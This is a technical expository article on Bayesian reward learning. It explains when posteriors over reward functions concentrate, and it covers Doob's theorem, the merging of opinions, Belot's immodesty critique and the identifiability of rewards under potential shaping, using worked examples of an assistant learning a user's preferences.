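# When Bayesian posteriors over rewards concentrate and when they do not

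## Reward learning as Bayesian inference

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people value from what they do. Researchers use it because programmers who write a machine's goal by hand tend to leave something out. The evidence can come from a person performing the task, picking the better of two results, or stepping in to fix a mistake. From this evidence, the machine estimates a reward function, which is a rule that assigns each situation or outcome a number representing how much the person values it. A Bayesian reward learner assigns probabilities to many reward functions, rather than settling on one, and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives.

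In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) trace the appeal of treating reward learning as Bayesian inference to three principles that Stuart Russell proposed in 2019. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. If behaviour keeps supplying information, the machine's uncertainty should shrink. Whether it does, and whether the machine settles on the right preferences, depends a good deal on assumptions the designer makes before seeing any evidence.

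### What the learner starts with

Suppose an assistant drafts a short answer and a detailed one to each of a user's questions, shows both, and records which one the user picks. It does not know how much the user values brevity relative to detail, and the picks are its only evidence.

The designer has to supply a hypothesis space, which is the set of reward functions that the learner treats as possible. Here each of them puts some value on brevity and some on detail. The designer also supplies a prior, the learner's probability for each hypothesis before any evidence, and a human model, which describes how a person with given values chooses. The human model turns a reward function into a prediction about behaviour. The probability that a hypothesis gives to the behaviour actually observed is its likelihood, and Bayes' rule combines the pieces:

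P(r | c) = P(c | r) × P(r) / P(c)

In this formula, r is a reward function and c is a choice. P(r) is the prior, P(c | r) is the likelihood, and P(r | c) is the posterior, the learner's probability for r after seeing the choice. P(c) is the average likelihood across all reward functions, weighted by the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior sum to one. At the next choice, the learner applies the rule again with the posterior as the new prior.

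Much of the difficulty is in modelling the human. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, noticed that very different kinds of evidence fit one template. The person chooses from a set of options, each option corresponds to some behaviour of the machine, and the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). In a comparison, the options are the two results shown. In a demonstration, such as a user writing out the answer they wanted from an assistant, the options are everything the person could have done, which nobody lists. In a correction, such as a user striking two paragraphs from an assistant's draft, they are all the adjustments the person could have made, and the learner must work out what full course of behaviour each adjustment would have led to. Switching a robot off also fits the template, because the person could have left it running.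 Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can be wrong about options it never sees, and will then infer the reward less well. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the template to comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops.

With two options the template becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

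P(short) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r_short − r_detailed)))

The chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference in reward. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably people choose what they value more. Suppose the short answer is worth 0.85 more to the user than the detailed one. If β is 0, the user picks each answer half the time. If β is 1, the user picks the short answer 70% of the time, and if β is 5, almost 99% of the time. In the limit of infinite β, the user makes no mistakes, so each pick eliminates every reward function with the opposite ranking. At ordinary values of β, a surprising pick makes some reward functions less probable but eliminates none. *Preference Construction* (2025) lists this tolerance of human inconsistency among the reasons for using a posterior.

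Some papers use β for quantities unrelated to how reliably people choose. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), it is the weight on a penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during training, and in *RewardUQ* (2026), it sets the width of a confidence interval.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from an expert's behaviour. Early algorithms returned a single reward function, but in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued that the evidence rarely justifies a single answer. In their example, an expert keeps steering back to one state, from which a random transition leads to any of three states, including that same state. The observed behaviour would make sense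 if the reward were in any of the three, so they proposed keeping a probability distribution over the possible reward functions.

Their likelihood has the exponential form that Jeon and colleagues later generalised. An expert in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(α × Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter α corresponds to β and represents confidence in the expert's skill. They also assumed that the expert follows one fixed policy throughout, so the learner can multiply the probabilities of the separate actions together.

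Ramachandran and Amir proved that an earlier algorithm, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, returns the peak of this posterior under one particular prior, provided that the expert is optimal and the learner sees the expert's whole policy. They thought the peak was a poor summary because the posterior in these problems typically has several peaks. They also proved that a learner that must act on its present posterior does best, on average, by acting optimally for the mean reward function. The learner should therefore act the same way under a narrow posterior as under a wide one with the same mean, as long as it cannot gather more evidence.

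Computing the posterior takes a lot of computation. The original method draws samples by a random walk through the space of reward functions, and has to keep track of the optimal policy as it goes. Bajgar and colleagues avoid much of this work by estimating Q* first and calculating the reward from it, and their method is the first Bayesian one to train from raw pixels. They also found that a faster 2021 method, by Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar, reports a posterior much narrower than the true one because it keeps only one estimate of Q*. A narrow posterior may therefore result from an approximation in the computation rather than from evidence about the reward.

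### One update in full

In a simple example, an assistant has only two hypotheses about how a user chooses between a short answer and a detailed one. The user picks the short answer 70% of the time under hypothesis 1 and 40% of the time under hypothesis 2. In a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the short answer's reward is therefore 0.85 higher than the detailed answer's under hypothesis 1 and 0.41 lower under hypothesis 2. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5.

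The user picks the short answer. That pick has a probability of 0.7 under hypothesis 1 and 0.4 under hypothesis 2. Multiplying these by the prior gives 0.35 and 0.20, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.55, gives posteriors of about 64% and 36%. If the user had picked the detailed answer, the likelihoods would have been 0.3 and 0.6, and hypothesis 1 would have dropped to 33%.

Over a long run it is easier to follow the odds, the probability of hypothesis 1 divided by that of hypothesis 2. Each short pick multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and each detailed pick multiplies them by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Taking the natural logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so a short pick adds 0.560 nats (natural-log units) to the log odds and a detailed pick subtracts 0.693. Only the number of picks of each kind matters, not their order.

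Now suppose hypothesis 1 is true. Seven picks in ten are short, on average, so the expected change per pick is

0.7 × 0.560 − 0.3 × 0.693 = 0.184 nats.

This number is the KL divergence of hypothesis 2 from hypothesis 1, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951. For a true distribution P and a rival Q, it is the sum over possible observations x of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)), which is the average log-likelihood advantage of the truth over the rival per observation. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric: if hypothesis 2 were true, evidence would build up in its favour at 0.192 nats per pick rather than 0.184.

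A gain of 0.184 per pick compounds, so the typical odds are about 6 to 1 after 10 picks, 40 to 1 after 20, and 9,800 to 1 after 50. "Typical" means that the user picks the short answer exactly as often as hypothesis 1 predicts, 35 times in 50. Chance can change the odds after 50 picks a great deal. They are about 230 to 1 with 32 short picks and about 420,000 to 1 with 38. With 27 or fewer short picks, the odds favour the false hypothesis, which happens a little more than 1% of the time.

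At odds of 9,800 to 1, the assistant has almost no uncertainty left about the reward function, but it still cannot be sure what the user will pick next. It forecasts a 70% chance of the short answer, and if hypothesis 1 is true, no further evidence will improve that forecast. The user's choices are partly random, and β describes that randomness separately from the reward function.

The same reasoning covers any finite list of hypotheses, as Bhattacharya, Pati and colleagues (2019) show in their lecture notes in *Frontiers of Statistics*. Suppose one hypothesis on the list is true and the observations are independent draws from it. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood advantage of the true hypothesis over each rival approaches the KL divergence between them. If that divergence is above zero, the rival's posterior probability shrinks exponentially. The argument holds only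 if the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior above zero and each rival makes different predictions from it.

### Settling, concentrating and being right

A posterior settles when its probabilities stop changing. It concentrates when it puts nearly all its probability in an ever smaller region of the hypothesis space. It is consistent when that region shrinks around the true hypothesis, which is roughly the definition in *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008). People tend to treat these properties as the same, perhaps because all three occur together in the example above.

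A posterior can easily settle without concentrating on one reward function. Suppose hypothesis 1 has two versions, one in which the user dislikes length and one in which the user dislikes padding. Every detailed answer the assistant drafts is also padded, so both versions predict that the user will pick the short answer 70% of the time. Each pick multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at its prior value. If the two versions start out equally likely, the probability of hypothesis 2 falls toward zero as before and the posterior settles at half on each version. A thousand more picks of the same kind would not separate them, though one long answer without padding might. Reward functions that the available kind of evidence can never distinguish form an equivalence class.

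A posterior can also concentrate on a wrong hypothesis. If a user picks the short answer 60% of the time, neither of the original hypotheses is correct, but the posterior will still concentrate on hypothesis 1. This is a case of misspecification, in which no hypothesis in the space describes how the evidence arises. The assistant's odds would look much the same as if hypothesis 1 were true, because they keep growing in both cases.

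### Learners that keep only one answer

Many of the systems in use do not compute a posterior. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training language models on people's preferences, developers first train a reward model, a network that scores any answer to any prompt. They choose its parameters to make a set of human comparisons as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. This produces a point estimate, a single reward function with no indication of how firmly the data support it, and *RewardUQ* criticises the standard method for this. Inverse reinforcement learning at scale also generally learns a single reward function, according to Bajgar and colleagues, who list navigation in Google Maps and self-driving vehicles in heavy traffic among its applications.

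A point estimate leaves out the learner's uncertainty. In the assistant example, 7 short picks out of 10 and 700 out of 1,000 both give a point estimate of 70%. A Bayesian learner that began by treating every percentage as equally likely would have a posterior standard deviation of about 13 percentage points after the smaller sample and about 1.4 after the larger.

A point estimate still raises the questions about evidence and misspecification. With a flat prior, it is the peak of the posterior, so anything that shifts the peak to the wrong place also shifts the estimate. If the user's comparisons cannot separate a dislike of length from a dislike of padding, training will still produce a definite score for a long unpadded answer, but that score will depend on something other than the user's picks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) formalizes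 the link to Bayesian inference by deriving the standard reward model as a special case of a Bayesian one.

Researchers have ways to restore some of the uncertainty. An ensemble trains several reward models, or several small final sections on top of one shared network, and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. A Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the single best set of parameters. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies this to the last section of a trained reward model, which has about 512 parameters, and keeps the large network underneath frozen. This takes little compute, but the resulting posterior covers only the parameters in that last section. If the frozen network does not represent the difference between length and padding, that posterior cannot reveal the problem.

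A language model may also have something like a posterior even if nobody built one in. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a task close to the assistant's. A simulated user has fixed preferences over the departure time, duration, stops and price of flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. A model trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian learner matched that learner's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the user's true choices, which is the more usual method. The researchers then decoded each model's belief about the user from its internal activity. After the fifth round, the belief's KL divergence from the ideal posterior was 0.35 for the imitator and 0.45 for the other model.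 The second model's beliefs also contained more information about the user than its recommendations used.

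## What an agent's expectation of certainty proves

Under fairly general conditions, a Bayesian reward learner expects, before it sees any evidence, that it will eventually become certain and be right. This follows from Bayes' rule, so it holds whether the agent's prior is good or terrible.

### Expecting to learn

Take the assistant with the 70% and 40% hypotheses, for which a short pick would raise hypothesis 1 from 50% to 63.6% and a detailed pick would lower it to 33.3%. The assistant forecasts these picks with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so the average of the two posteriors is 0.55 × 0.636 + 0.45 × 0.333 = 0.5, which is where it began. The same thing happens with any prior and any human model:

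Σ P(c) × P(r | c) = Σ P(c | r) × P(r) = P(r)

The sums run over the possible choices c. The first step applies Bayes' rule and cancels P(c), and the second holds because the likelihoods under any one reward function sum to one. Such a sequence is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. If the assistant expected its probability for hypothesis 1 to rise, it would already have a reason to raise that probability.

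What the agent can expect is a narrower posterior. For any quantity R that it is unsure about, the law of total variance gives

Var(R) = E[Var(R | c)] + Var(E[R | c])

The left side is the agent's present variance. On the right, the first term is the variance it expects after the next choice, and the second measures how far that choice is likely to move its estimate. The second term cannot be negative, so the agent never expects its variance to rise. It expects no change only if no possible choice would move the estimate. In the example, let R be 1 if hypothesis 1 is true and 0 otherwise. The assistant's variance is 0.25 now, and it expects a variance of 0.227 after one pick.

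A particular pick can still leave the assistant less sure. Once it has reached 90% for hypothesis 1, a detailed pick would take it back to 82% and raise its variance from 0.09 to 0.149. But it thinks a short pick is twice as likely, and a short pick would cut the variance to 0.056, so on average it expects a small fall, to 0.087. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, one of a series of online lectures on quantitative economics, shows more generally that the more informative of two experiments lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as the other on every concave measure of uncertainty, including variance and entropy.

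All of these averages use the agent's own forecasts. The first pick would, on average, move the assistant's probability for hypothesis 1 from 50% to 54.5% if hypothesis 1 were true, and to 45.5% if hypothesis 2 were true. The assistant considers the two cases equally likely, so it expects to move toward the truth without knowing which direction that is. If neither hypothesis describes the user, there is no guarantee that its expectations will match what happens.

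### Settling short of certainty

Changes in a martingale at different times are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up. For a probability that starts at p, the sum cannot exceed p(1 − p). An assistant that starts at 50% expects the squared changes to total at most 0.25 over an endless series of picks, and the first pick alone contributes about 0.023, so it cannot expect to swing between 30% and 70% for ever. The martingale convergence theorem implies that, with probability one, the agent's probability for any hypothesis approaches a limit.

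Huttegger points out in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that if even infinitely many observations would not determine whether a proposition is true, its probability still converges, but the limit can be anywhere between zero and one.

The assistant was in this position when every detailed answer was also padded. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 that the user dislikes length, 1/4 that the user dislikes padding, and 1/2 on hypothesis 2. Its variance on whether the user dislikes length is 0.1875. The probability that the user dislikes length will settle at 1/2 if hypothesis 2 is false and at 0 if it is true, so the assistant can calculate in advance that its expected variance will fall to 0.125 and stop there. An agent's expectation of certainty therefore shows that the evidence can distinguish the hypotheses in the agent's own model. Whether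 the evidence can do so in practice is a question about identifiability.

### Doob's theorem

In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob gave conditions under which the posterior reaches certainty about the right hypothesis. Miller (2018) calls Doob's justification "hardly even a sketch" and provides a full proof in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*.

The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is a random draw from the prior. Given that hypothesis, the observations are independent and all follow the distribution it specifies. Different hypotheses must specify different distributions (identifiability). The theorem also has two technical conditions, which are that the hypotheses and observations belong to well-behaved spaces (Borel subsets of complete separable metric spaces, which include finite lists, real numbers and vectors) and that the probability of each event is a measurable function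 of the hypothesis.

Under these conditions, with probability one, the posterior mean of any quantity with a finite prior expectation converges to the true value, and the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of the true hypothesis approaches one. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) restates this result and adds that the posterior variance also converges, which follows from applying the result about means to a quantity and to its square.

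The posterior mean is a martingale, so it converges to the mean the agent would hold after seeing the entire infinite sequence of observations. By the law of large numbers, that sequence gives the exact long-run frequency of every kind of observation, and by identifiability only one hypothesis matches those frequencies. An agent that had seen the whole sequence would therefore know the true hypothesis, so the posterior mean converges to the true value. Most of Miller's proof is spent showing that the map from infinite sequences to hypotheses is measurable, which the conditional expectation step requires.

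Miller extends the result from posterior means to posterior concentration by applying it to the probabilities of countably many small regions. The regions are chosen so that every neighbourhood of a hypothesis contains a region that includes that hypothesis. For each region, convergence may fail on a set of hypotheses with prior probability zero. There are countably many of these sets, so their union also has prior probability zero.

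Doob's theorem as stated requires independent, identically distributed observations, so it does not cover a reward-learning assistant that chooses its next question based on earlier picks. The assistant's probabilities are still a martingale and still converge. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes the theorem's proof technique as hard to extend.

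### Certainty by the agent's own lights

In Doob's theorem, "with probability one" means probability one under the agent's own prior. The posterior is consistent at every hypothesis in some set to which the prior gives probability one, but the theorem guarantees nothing for hypotheses outside that set. Miller reports an extreme example that critics have used against the theorem. If a prior puts all its weight on a single hypothesis, every condition of the theorem holds and the agent is sure of reaching the truth, but it will do so only if that hypothesis is correct.

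In a milder case that is easier to overlook, the assistant with only the 70% and 40% hypotheses will settle on 70% for a user whose true share is 60%. Yet before the first pick, it assigned probability one to settling on the right hypothesis. An assistant whose list included 60% would have assigned the same probability, so their certainty does not show which of them will be wrong.

Widening the prior helps, but it always excludes some possibilities. An assistant that starts with a flat prior over every percentage from 0 to 100 can learn that a user picks the short answer 60% of the time. But its prior gives zero probability to a user alternating forever between short and detailed answers. With such a user, the assistant's posterior will narrow around 50% and it will treat each pick as a toss-up, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every pick.

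Miller defends the theorem as useful when the prior is well chosen. If a reward function has finitely many parameters, the parameters are identifiable, and the prior density is positive everywhere, then posterior consistency can fail only on a set of hypotheses with zero volume. Miller concedes that this does not show whether the posterior will converge to any particular hypothesis if it is true, and that with infinitely many parameters the set of failures can be very large. Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem guarantees consistency for individual hypotheses, but it requires stronger conditions on the prior and the model. Neither guarantee applies when the hypothesis space does not contain the true account of the user.

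### Agreement between agents

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that shared evidence brings together the forecasts of agents with different priors, under a condition that QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out. Agreement among such agents might seem to prove more than one agent's confidence, which proves little.

Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities for the entire sequence of observations. Suppose Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. After n observations, let d_n be the largest difference between the two agents' probabilities for any event in the remaining future. Then d_n goes to zero with probability one under Q. For the agent with probabilities P to be equally sure of this, P must also be absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

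The proof is another use of martingales. Let Z_n be the probability that Q gave to the observations so far, divided by the probability that P gave to them. Under P this ratio is a martingale and settles at some limit Z. The gap between the agents turns out to be

d_n = E_P[ |Z − Z_n|, given the observations so far ] / (2 × Z_n)

As the ratio settles, the numerator goes to zero. Under Q, the denominator approaches a positive number with probability one, so the fraction also goes to zero. Without the condition, merging can fail completely. If one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and another is certain it does so 40% of the time, each rules out the long-run frequency the other expects, and d_n stays at 1 however long they watch.

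QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who starts out expecting 11% heads and an optimist who expects 89%, both watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. The gap over the whole future, d_n, has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. It closes more slowly because it also covers bets on the long-run frequency. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not strictly apply to this simulation, because both agents have smooth priors that give zero probability to a bias of exactly 65%, so a run from this coin belongs to the exceptional set that the theorem excludes. The agents do merge, but to prove it QuantEcon needs the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which concerns posteriors that come to resemble a normal distribution.

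A more serious limitation for a reward learner is that the theorem concerns forecasts of observations, and rewards are not observations. Suppose two assistants watch the same user and both know that the user picks the short answer 70% of the time. One is 90% sure that the user dislikes length, and the other is 90% sure that the user dislikes padding instead. If every long answer the user is offered is padded, the assistants' forecasts are identical from the start, so d_n is zero. But their probabilities that the user dislikes length stay 80 percentage points apart forever, and they would disagree about whether to give the user a long answer with no padding.

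Agents can also agree and both be wrong. This would happen to any two assistants that consider only the 70% and 40% hypotheses when the user picks the short answer 60% of the time.

### Expecting to be well calibrated

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a Bayesian must expect to be well calibrated. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) presents a version of the result in which a forecaster announces a probability of snow each day. The error for a day is the forecast minus the outcome, where snow counts as 1 and no snow as 0. The forecaster is certain that the average error will go to zero in the long run, both over the days with forecasts of at least 50% and over the days with lower ones.

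Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each forecast error has an expected value of zero whatever has happened before, so over a long period the errors should cancel out. This argument does not require independent observations or an identifiable model, so it covers more agents than Doob's theorem does.

The assistant with the 70% and 40% hypotheses will fail this test if the user picks the short answer 60% of the time. Its forecasts approach 70% and stay there, 10 percentage points too high, although it gave a lasting error like this a probability of zero. Anyone who keeps a record of the forecasts can see the error, since a gap of that size is more than four standard deviations after 400 picks. Passing the test is less informative than failing it. The assistant with the flat prior passes when the user strictly alternates, because its forecasts approach 50% and half of the picks are short.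 The two assistants that disagree about length and padding also pass.

### Belot's charge of immodesty

Belot argues that convergence theorems are a liability for Bayesianism as an account of rational belief, because they imply that a Bayesian agent must be certain of success even at tasks where failure is the normal outcome.

The argument uses questions that no finite amount of evidence can settle. An example is whether a user who chooses between two lengths of answer will eventually stick to one. Whatever the user has done so far, both outcomes remain possible. Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, after any finite record, some further evidence would bring the probability of "yes" to at least a half and other further evidence would bring it below a half. To succeed, the agent needs only to reach a point after which its probability of "yes" stays at or above a half if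 the true answer is yes, or below a half if it is no.

Belot shows that for every open-minded agent, some sequence will defeat it. The sequence alternates forever between picks that push the agent's probability above a half and picks that pull it back below. Open-mindedness guarantees that such picks always exist. A prior that is not open-minded fails too, because at some point its probability stays on one side of a half whatever picks follow, while both answers are still possible.

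Belot then argues that the defeating sequences are typical. Under a topology, which specifies which sequences lie close together, some sets of infinite sequences count as negligibly small, or meagre. Suppose two players take turns adding a finite block of picks to a growing sequence. A set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always keeps the completed sequence out of it. Against an open-minded agent, the second player can use each turn to push the agent's probability above a half and then below. The sequences on which the agent succeeds therefore form a meagre set, and those on which it fails are typical in this sense. Yet the agent's prior assigns the failures a total probability of zero, because the complete sequence determines the answer and the martingale theorem applies. Moving some probability onto the troublesome sequences does not help, because an agent with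 the new prior also fails on infinitely many sequences.

The second player can also make a forecaster miscalibrated by choosing snow whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50% and no snow otherwise.

Belot's comparison between problems is perhaps more useful than the topology for judging a reward learner. Learning the bias of a coin is easy, and typical Bayesian agents essentially always succeed. Learning the probabilities in a process with infinitely many possible outcomes is much harder, and typical priors fail for typical truths. Agents are equally certain of success in both cases, so their certainty is no evidence that a problem is easy.

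### Four replies

In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022), Jessi Cisewski and colleagues object to the use of topology. They argue that Belot's conditions are self-defeating because they demand extreme opinions of their own, for example about long-run frequencies. In the game, the second player can use each turn to add enough short picks to bring the share of short picks above 99%, and then enough detailed ones to bring it below 1%, so in a topologically typical sequence that share never settles down. An agent that used topology to judge what is probable would have to be nearly sure that its user will behave like this, and that is not a modest opinion. Cisewski and colleagues suggest judging modesty by whether rival opinions respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their disagreements.

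This objection seems right about topology, and Belot's conclusion also depends on which problem the agent faces. *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence to the truth is also topologically typical for several natural classes of problem, although any sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not. But the complaint that agents are certain that they will converge to the truth, whether or not their priors justify that certainty, does not depend on topology.

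Huttegger objects to the use of infinity because nobody observes an infinite sequence, and every finite record is compatible both with sequences on which the agent succeeds and with sequences on which it fails. Huttegger proposes a framework, due to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, that treats two events as the same if they differ only by something of probability zero. The set of failures then counts as empty, so convergence has no exceptions. Huttegger also doubts that open-mindedness is always a virtue. Someone who treats the picks as tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias will reasonably conclude, after one short pick and one detailed pick, that the user will never settle on one length for good.

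However, the agent's prior determines which events have probability zero, and Huttegger acknowledges that these events will differ between agents with different priors. The assistant with the 70% and 40% hypotheses gives probability zero to a long-run share of 60%, as it does to Belot's strange sequences, although plenty of real users might have a 60% share. The reply therefore addresses Belot's examples but offers little protection against an ordinary mistake in the prior.

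Adam Elga's reply is to give up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, there can be a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has a probability of zero but some number is certain to win. The convergence theorems depend on the rule, and Huttegger notes that an agent that drops it can be modest enough to be certain that it will not converge to the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that this modesty has a drawback, since such agents' probabilities can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. Reward learners generally use finite lists of hypotheses or ordinary probability densities, both of which obey the rule, so they cannot be modest in Elga's way.

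Brian Weatherson, in *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision* (2015), accepts the argument against agents with a single precise prior but denies that it extends neatly to imprecise Bayesians, who hold a set of priors. An imprecise agent can hold one prior that allows only for users who pick the short answer 70% or 40% of the time, and another that allows only for 60%. Under each prior, its own posterior is certain to converge on the truth and the other's is certain not to, so the agent has no settled confidence in either. This is a more honest state for a reward learner than the certainty of a single prior, but it depends on someone having thought of the second prior. If every prior in the set treats the user's picks as independent, none allows for a user who alternates.

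## Finding the rewards that the evidence cannot tell apart

Doob's theorem leads to the right hypothesis only if different hypotheses predict different evidence. A designer who takes the human model as known can check this before any user makes a choice. The designer writes down the likelihood and finds every change to the reward function that leaves the likelihood of all possible evidence the same. Reward functions that differ only by such changes form an equivalence class. The designer then checks whether any of those changes would alter a decision the agent will face.

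For a choice between two answers, the check takes a few lines. The Bradley–Terry likelihood depends on the rewards only through β × (r_short − r_detailed), so adding the same number to both rewards leaves it unchanged. If the designer knows β, no other change does, because each long-run share of short picks corresponds to exactly one difference in reward. (If β is unknown, doubling both rewards and halving β also changes nothing, which is one of several ambiguities that an unknown human model brings.)

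The added number is harmless if the assistant gives exactly one answer to each question, but it can matter if the assistant decides when to stop. Suppose each further answer is worth −0.5 to a user who would rather stop, and stopping is worth 0. Adding 1 to the reward of every answer makes each extra one worth +0.5, so the assistant never stops. Comparing one answer with another would not reveal the mistake. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, states more generally that constants are harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or controlled. It also warns that an apparent preference for staying home may reflect childcare or a lack of transport, so the designer has to know which options the person had.

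*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in general terms. It treats a source of evidence as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the evidence that reward function would produce in unlimited amounts. A second function, g, represents the designer's purpose and might return the best policy (a policy gives the probability of each action in each state). The evidence is good enough for the purpose if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. Processing the evidence cannot reduce the ambiguity, because anything a learner computes from f is at least as ambiguous as f. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) does the same for comparisons that involve several objectives. It first describes the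 rewards that produce the same comparisons, then examines which guarantees still hold.

### Constant rewards

Equivalence classes can be very large when the evidence is a demonstration. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Fischer (2012) restates their condition for an expert who always takes action a₁:

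(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every other action a

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor, the weight on reward one step later. The inverse matrix times R gives the total discounted reward from each state if the expert keeps taking a₁. The condition therefore requires a₁ to lead, on average, to states at least as good as any other action does.

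If R is the same in every state, all states are equally good and the left side is zero. The condition then holds whatever the expert does, so any behaviour could come from an expert who cares about nothing.

A Bayesian learner can usually rule out a constant reward, depending on its model of the human. In the exponential model, a person with a constant reward is equally likely to take any action, so the probability of choosing a particular one of two actions 20 times in a row is about one in a million. But if the learner gives full likelihood to every reward under which the behaviour is optimal, no amount of observation will rule out the constant reward.

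### Potential shaping

Noise in the human model does not remove another ambiguity, called potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where an episode ends, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The change gives credit for entering a state and takes it back on leaving. Over a whole episode the sum is

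[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no action can affect. Ng, Harada and Russell used this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) to show that shaping preserves the optimal policies. Porteus published an earlier version of the result in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: without further assumptions about the environment, shaping is the only added term guaranteed to preserve optimal policies. In a single known environment, other changes can preserve them too.

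Suppose an assistant watches a person write reports. The person can write one directly for a reward of 6, or make an outline first and write a better report one step later for a reward of 10. Call this reward function R. With γ = 0.9, outlining first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 in total. Now set Φ to 5 for the state of having an outline and to 0 elsewhere. Under the shaped reward R′, making the outline gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and writing the report from it gives 10 − 5 = 5. The total is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before.

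With β = 1, both reward functions give a 95% chance that the person will outline first. The assistant therefore cannot tell a person who likes making outlines from one who makes them only for the sake of the report.

### What each kind of evidence identifies

The table gives the results that Skalse and colleagues proved for unlimited evidence from one fixed environment, assuming the model of the human is correct. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions. "Redistribution" means changing the rewards of an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

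| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A noisy expert's choice probabilities in every state | Potential shaping; redistribution |
| The exact total reward of each complete trajectory | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the starting states; any change to steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with Φ equal at all starting states; any change to steps nobody can reach |
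| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | Only changes to impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive rescaling and changes to impossible steps; more in some environments |
| Preferences between gambles over complete trajectories | Shaping with Φ equal at all starting states; positive rescaling; any change to steps nobody can reach |

Noisy comparisons identify more about the reward than noiseless ones, because how often a person errs shows how much better one result is than the other. If a person picks the better result 70% of the time in one comparison and 99% in another, the difference in reward is larger in the second. A person who never makes mistakes reveals only which result is better. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

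Fragments are useful because they let the learner ask about a step on its own. In the report example, the assistant could ask the person to compare making an outline with doing nothing. Under R, the person would pick the outline half the time, and under R′, 99% of the time. This works only if the person judges the outline without considering the report it could lead to.

For an agent that will act in the environment where it learned, most of the ambiguities in the table don't matter, because all the remaining reward functions have the same optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons are the main exception. If a person ranks C above B and B above A, we still can't tell whether they would swap B for an even chance of A or C. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis of noisy experts to much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. There too,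 the undetectable changes to the reward function are potential shaping and changes to the rewards for events that never happen.

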